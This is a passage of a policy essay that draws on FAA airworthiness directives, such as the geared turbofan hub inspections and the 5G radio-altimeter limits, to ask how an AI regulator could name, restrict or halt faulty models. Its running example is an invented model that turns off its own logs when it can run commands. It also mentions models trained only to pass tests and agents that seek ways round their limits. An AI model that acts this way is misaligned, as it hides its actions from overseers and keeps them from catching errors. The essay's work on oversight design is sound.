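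A name without a version number would be too broad, because it would also cover Heron 3.1, which did not have the fault. Customers would then lose the obvious replacement. The agency should require developers to assign a new version number whenever they change the weights and to keep a dated list of versions. This would cost little, and the agency could check a version on the developer's servers by calculating its hash.

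Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a particular job. A law firm might fine-tune Heron 3.2 on contracts and call the result ClauseBot. ClauseBot would have a different name and hash, but it might still turn off its logs whenever it could run commands. Only the lineage paragraph would cover ClauseBot automatically.

The firm might object that its model is safe, and it could be right, since the extra training may have removed the behavior. Section 39.17 handles this fairly, because the directive would still cover ClauseBot but the firm could ask for an exemption and justify it. If ClauseBot could only answer questions, it would be in Group 2, and the firm could keep using it without asking for one.

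Testing a model for a rare fault takes many runs. A model that turned off its logs once in 100 runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no fault in 300 independent test runs. If it did so once in 10,000 runs, the agency would need 30,000 runs for the same confidence. A small firm may not be able to afford that, so the agency should offer to run the test itself. Keeping part of the test secret would make it harder to train a model just to pass.

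The lineage paragraph could become too broad. After several rounds of training by different companies, a descendant of Heron 3.2 might have little in common with it. People can also combine the weights of several models, giving the result more than one ancestor. The agency could narrow the paragraph by exempting whole families of models once tests showed that they no longer had the fault.

Compression is a simpler case. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 16 bits and about 50 gigabytes if each is stored in four. Rounding the weights to fit changes the file's hash, but the model usually behaves much like the original. An agency that held the original weights could compare the two sets of weights and would probably see that one came from the other, even if nobody had recorded the conversion. It could often do the same with a lightly fine-tuned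 copy.

### A smaller model trained on the outputs

A developer can also train a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. The two may share no weights, so comparing their files would not reveal the connection. The agency could extend lineage to cover training data, but the directive would then apply too broadly. It would cover a model trained on recipes written by Heron 3.2, even though recipes are unlikely to teach a model to turn off its logs.

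This resembles the case of the MD-11 and the DC-10, where the FAA considered whether the aircraft had similar pylons, not whether one descended from the other. An AI agency should test the smaller model for the dangerous behaviour and add the model to Annex B if the behaviour is present. Training records would still help the agency decide which models to test first.

If the directive covered any model that fails the test, instead of listing models by name, a company that had not run the test could not know whether the directive applied to it, and two companies might run the test differently and get different results. The FAA listed the nine extra MD-10 and DC-10 models by name, so their owners did not have to judge for themselves whether a pylon was similar enough.

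### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so how an order should identify them depends on where the fault is. If the agency found a fault in the weights, an order naming only Fable 5 would wrongly leave out Mythos 5. If the agency was worried only about the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, an order based on the weights would also stop Mythos 5, whose trusted users were intentionally given a less protected model.

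A test of behaviour could be misleading here. Mythos 5 might well look more dangerous than Fable 5 in such a test, but its danger depended partly on who could use it, which the test would not measure.

Product names were enough for the Commerce Department's order but less useful for describing the repair. Fable 5 returned in July under the same name with a new classifier. If Anthropic did not change the weights, their hash would have been the same too. A regulator that wanted to ban the June version and allow the July one would have had to specify the safeguards.

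EASA had a similar problem with L104, which was dangerous in some A320s but not in others, and used the configurations Airbus listed to tell them apart. For a hosted AI model, the equivalent would be a record of the weights, filters, standing instructions and tools in each product, with the dates of any changes. The developer would have to keep this record before anything went wrong, because the agency could not reconstruct it within a few hours.

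### Downloaded weights

If Heron 3.2's weights were public, a hash would still be useful because a website that hosts models could compare its files with Annex A and remove exact copies without judging anyone's intentions. But a user could change the hash just by saving the same weights in a different file format, and anyone could rename the model.

The lineage paragraph would legally cover all these copies, but the agency would not know where most of them were. It would have no equivalent of the FAA's aircraft register, and requiring everyone with a copy at home to register would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce.

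A more practical rule would require companies that run models for other people, or run many agents at once, to record which weights they started from. Data centres that rent them machines could ask for that record, so a manager who received an order would know which customers to call. Someone running a renamed copy on a private computer would still escape the order, and better wording in the applicability statement would not change that.

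## Engine and component directives as a pattern for foundation models

A contract checker and a coding assistant may run on the same foundation model, a general AI model on which many companies build products. A fault in that model can affect every product built on it, much as a fault in an engine can affect every aircraft that uses it. When an engine has a fault, the FAA issues a directive on the engine instead of one for each type of aircraft that uses it.

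### One part in many aircraft

Engines and propellers have their own type certificates. The FAA certified the newest version of Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan engine in February 2025, according to the company's parent, RTX (2026). The European regulator accepted that approval in October, but did not certify the Airbus A320neo family with the new engine until April 2026. Appliances, such as instruments and radios, usually have no type certificate, but part 39 counts them as products, so the FAA can issue directives on them too.

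An engine directive typically lists engine models and the part numbers of suspect components, and it need not name any aircraft. Anyone who operates an aircraft with a listed engine must do the required work. The directive doesn't apply to an airline that bought the same aircraft with a rival engine.

### The geared turbofan directives

The geared turbofan's problems started with an older engine, the V2500. On 18 March 2020, a turbine disc in a V2500 broke apart on an Airbus A321, and debris went through the engine's cowling. Three days later, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive ordering operators to remove certain discs. The manufacturer found a flaw in the metal and then identified suspect discs in the geared turbofans of the A320neo. Further directives covered those discs in 2021 and 2022.

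On 24 December 2022, a compressor part failed in an A320neo's engine, and the crew abandoned the takeoff. Pratt & Whitney reviewed its records and concluded that some turbine hubs, the discs that hold the turbine blades, could fail much earlier than it had thought. In August 2023 it told airlines to take the affected engines out of service by 15 September. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2023), issued without prior public comment, required ultrasonic inspections within 30 days of 28 August and covered only 20 engines on US aircraft.

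The manufacturer makes these parts from nickel powder, and it had found that flaws in certain batches put many more of them at risk. The FAA had time to take comments on this larger group, and in March 2024 it published a directive covering 430 US engines. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2024), published the same day, covered another 121 engines in two related series, which power the Airbus A220 and Embraer's E2 jets, according to AirInsight. The failure that prompted this second directive had happened on an A320neo.

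The larger directive set deadlines based on the part, the engine's thrust and the number of flights. The table gives the deadlines for one kind of turbine hub that had not been inspected before the directive took effect on 11 April 2024.

| Flights made by 11 April 2024 | Lower thrust: first inspection by | Lower thrust: replacement by | Higher thrust: first inspection by | Higher thrust: replacement by |
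|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,800 flights | 7,000 flights | 2,800 flights | 5,000 flights |
| 3,000 | 3,800 flights | 7,000 flights | 3,100 flights | 5,000 flights |
| 6,950 | 7,050 flights | 7,050 flights | 7,050 flights | 7,050 flights |

The FAA treated 100 flights as about a month of operation, so a new hub in a lower-thrust engine could fly for just over three years before its first inspection. If a hub had already passed a limit, or was about to, operators had 100 more flights to inspect it. They also had only 100 flights to inspect hubs on the manufacturer's list of especially suspect parts, and they had to remove some uninspected ones before the next flight.

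Vietnam Airlines asked for a sliding scale, arguing that an engine 200 flights over the limit should get more time than one 1,000 flights over. The FAA refused. A sliding scale might have been fairer to airlines, but it would have kept parts in service longer past their limits.

Eleven commenters asked the FAA to exempt parts made from defect-free powder. It agreed to exempt parts made from powder produced before November 2015 or after September 2021, but only if the serial number was on Pratt & Whitney's list or the original manufacturing records showed the date. Some airlines wanted the exemption to cover future editions of the list automatically, but the FAA would not approve a document it had not seen. An AI regulator should likewise review each new edition of a developer's exemption list, because otherwise the developer could exempt its own model by editing the list.

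### Hundreds of aircraft still stopped flying

None of these directives banned the A320neo, but RTX expected an average of 350 aircraft to be on the ground between 2024 and 2026, with a peak of 600 to 650, according to AviationPros' *Pratt & Whitney Investigation To Take Hundreds of Jets Out of Service*.

The main difficulty was getting engines through the repair shops. Aviation Week's *RTX Removal Program To Address GTF Problems* reported that material shortages had slowed repairs and already grounded about 10 per cent of the fleet before airlines had to remove another 600 to 700 engines. In August 2026, Reuters' *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* reported that aircraft were returning to service. Pratt & Whitney expects its recovery to take until the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *Pratt & Whitney targets end of decade for full GTF recovery*.

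A staged deadline therefore helps only if operators can get the repair in time. The FAA's cost estimate for the 430 engines, about $152 million in total, covered labour and parts but not the income airlines would lose while aircraft waited.

### The radio altimeter directives

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground. Pilots and automatic systems depend on it for landing in poor visibility. In late 2021, US wireless companies were about to start 5G service on frequencies close to those the altimeters use, and the FAA feared that interference could produce false readings even though the altimeters had not changed.

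The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2021) applied to any transport or commuter aeroplane with a radio altimeter, including 6,834 US aeroplanes. It named 19 manufacturers, but only as examples. The FAA found the unsafe condition likely in aeroplanes of many type designs because they all had a radio altimeter.

Operators had until 4 January 2022 to add a page to each flight manual prohibiting five kinds of operation that rely on the altimeter, such as automatic landings, but only at airports where the FAA announced interference. Pilots could still land there in other ways. Adding the page would cost about $85 per aircraft, although the FAA said it was uncertain about other effects, which could include diverted flights.

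Operators could avoid the restriction by proving through an alternative method of compliance that their altimeters were immune. Under the original plan, no aircraft could have landed in low visibility at the 88 most affected airports from 5 January. The wireless companies then delayed the service until 19 January, gave the FAA the location and power of their transmitters, and agreed to buffer zones around 50 airports. The FAA cleared 45 per cent of the US commercial fleet for low-visibility landings at many of the affected airports on 16 January, 78 per cent by 20 January and 90 per cent by 27 January.

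The FAA could work this quickly because it approved combinations of aircraft and altimeter models instead of testing each aircraft. Thirteen altimeter models were enough to reach 78 per cent. But a clearance did not apply everywhere. In February the FAA launched a map where pilots could look up their aircraft type, airport and runway, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2022).

The FAA's first list of dangerous operations was too short. In December it had decided that other systems using the altimeter did not need compulsory action yet. Less than six weeks later, it said interference could keep a Boeing 787's engines and brakes from switching to landing mode, so the aircraft might not stop on a wet or snowy runway. By late February it had also issued directives on the 747-8, 777, 757, 767 and several versions of the 737. Each type used the altimeter's readings differently,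 so the same faulty reading could have different effects.

In 2023 the FAA replaced the original directive. From July 2023, the limits applied throughout the contiguous United States to aeroplanes without altimeters that could tolerate 5G interference, and from February 2024 airlines could not fly them there at all. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) imposed similar rules for Canadian airspace, where protections against this interference were about to weaken. Operators of aeroplanes with altimeters already shown to be tolerant did not have to do anything.

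### Writing a directive for a shared AI model

Suppose four products are built on Heron 3.2, the invented model that sometimes turns off its logs when it can run commands on a computer. An agency could follow the pattern of the engine directives and issue one that names the model, wherever it runs, which would also cover products the agency didn't know about. It could then add directives for particular products, as the FAA did for the 787, if the fault had especially bad effects there. Missing logs are a nuisance in a coding assistant, but in a system controlling a power grid they could hide a mistake until it caused a blackout.

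The engine deadlines are harder to copy. A hub becomes more likely to crack with every flight, so a new one can safely wait. A model's weights do not wear out, so the fault may be as likely on the first task as on the millionth. An AI agency could instead set deadlines based on how much harm each product might do before its operator fixed it.

All the figures here and in the table below are invented. The fault occurs once in every 100,000 tasks in which the model can run commands, and the agency lets each product run until the expected number of serious incidents reaches 0.1.

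| Product | Tasks per day | Faults per day | Chance that a fault causes serious harm | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 days |
| Hospital scheduling | 20,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 50 days |
| Power grid control | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 2 | 2 days |
| Homework tutor that cannot run commands | 5,000,000 | 0 | Does not arise | Exempt |

The most heavily used product is exempt, and the least used has the shortest deadline. In practice the agency would be guessing at most of these figures, so it should set shorter deadlines for products that could kill people.

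Averages could also be badly misleading. Two hubs are unlikely to crack on the same day, but identical copies of a model could all meet the same trigger at once, for example after a popular piece of software changed. Staged deadlines would then give little protection. They would also be a poor choice for a fault that can be exploited, because attackers could learn from a published directive with a 50-day deadline how long they had to exploit it.

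The agency could exempt products based on records or tests, as the FAA did. The homework tutor's settings would show that it could not run commands, much as a serial number showed that a hub was made from sound powder. The power grid company might instead prove by testing that its own monitor recorded everything even when Heron turned off the logs. The agency should approve common set-ups offered by large cloud providers so that small companies don't have to do the testing themselves. Any customer using an approved set-up would be exempt, as airlines were if they had an approved combination of aircraft and altimeter.

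A directive should also include steps for companies to take until they have a repair. For Heron, the agency could require them to keep a separate record and either block commands or have a person watch each one.

### Reaching every company that uses the model

If Heron runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off every product at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Pratt & Whitney could not stop its engines remotely. A full halt is therefore much easier for a hosted model, but a staged halt still requires the developer to know what its customers use the model for. The developer may have only an account number for a customer and not know that the account belongs to a hospital.

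There may also be several companies between the developer and the user. For example, a software company may buy access to the model from a cloud provider and build a product for hospitals. The agency could require each company in the chain to keep an emergency contact for each of its business customers and pass on any directive within a day. This would cost far less than a public register of everyone who uses the model.

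If Heron's weights are public, each company that runs a copy has to act for itself, as each airline does. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. RTX says Pratt & Whitney has delivered geared turbofan engines for more than 2,700 aircraft to over 90 customers. But a popular open model could have thousands of corporate users, many of whom downloaded it without giving a name.

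The FAA also has incomplete knowledge of the fleet it regulates. In June 2026 it had no definitive figure for how many aeroplanes had received tolerant altimeters since July 2023, so it reused an old estimate of about 1,000 still without them. It acted anyway because each operator could check its own aircraft. An AI agency could likewise rely on companies to check their own products, but it would have to make sure they heard about the directive.

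### A replacement with faults of its own

An airline that removes a suspect hub can replace it with an approved one that does the same job. RTX describes the newest geared turbofan as fully interchangeable with the current engine. AI models are rarely interchangeable to that degree. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions and software to one model, and they may not work correctly with another.

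Suppose Heron makes an ordinary mistake in one of every 2,000 hospital scheduling tasks, while an unfamiliar replacement makes one in every 1,000. The hospital handles 20,000 tasks a day, so switching would add ten ordinary mistakes a day and prevent one logging fault every five days. The switch would reduce harm only if a logging fault were, on average, more than 50 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. It is doubtful that a logging fault in an appointment diary would be that harmful, though one in a power grid could well be.

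The FAA's engine directive defined which replacement hubs could be installed. An AI agency could likewise publish a list of models it had tested for Heron's fault, but the list would not reveal faults that only the replacements had. If the deadline allowed, the hospital should run the replacement alongside Heron for a few weeks and compare their answers before relying on the replacement.

Once a developer has repaired an AI model, it can copy the new weights almost for free, so its customers do not have to wait for parts as engine operators do. They might still have to wait for computing power if a halt sent them all to a rival on the same day.

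### Disabling one function or one group of users

The altimeter directive forbade a few kinds of landing but left thousands of aeroplanes in service. The equivalent for Heron would be to forbid it from running commands. The coding assistant could still suggest code for a programmer to run, and the homework tutor would work as before.

This works only if something outside the model enforces the limit. In the altimeter case, pilots could obey the ban whatever the instrument showed. Telling Heron not to run commands would rely on the faulty model to restrict itself, so the software around it should block them. Even that may fail with a model that looks for ways round its limits, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If the agency has good evidence of such behaviour, it should order a full halt.

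The agency should also expect its first list of forbidden functions to be incomplete, as the FAA's was. It could require companies to report any sign of the fault in functions not on the list, and widen the ban when they did. A full halt would avoid this problem, but would take the model away from everyone whose use of it was safe. It would still be justified for a fault that could kill many people before anyone noticed it.

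Limiting a model to vetted users, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5, can help against misuse, but it would not help with Heron, which would turn off its logs no matter who was using it.

If a model's weights were open, the agency would have to rely on each company to block the function or the users itself. A company could undo either restriction by changing a setting, and the agency would probably not find out until something went wrong.
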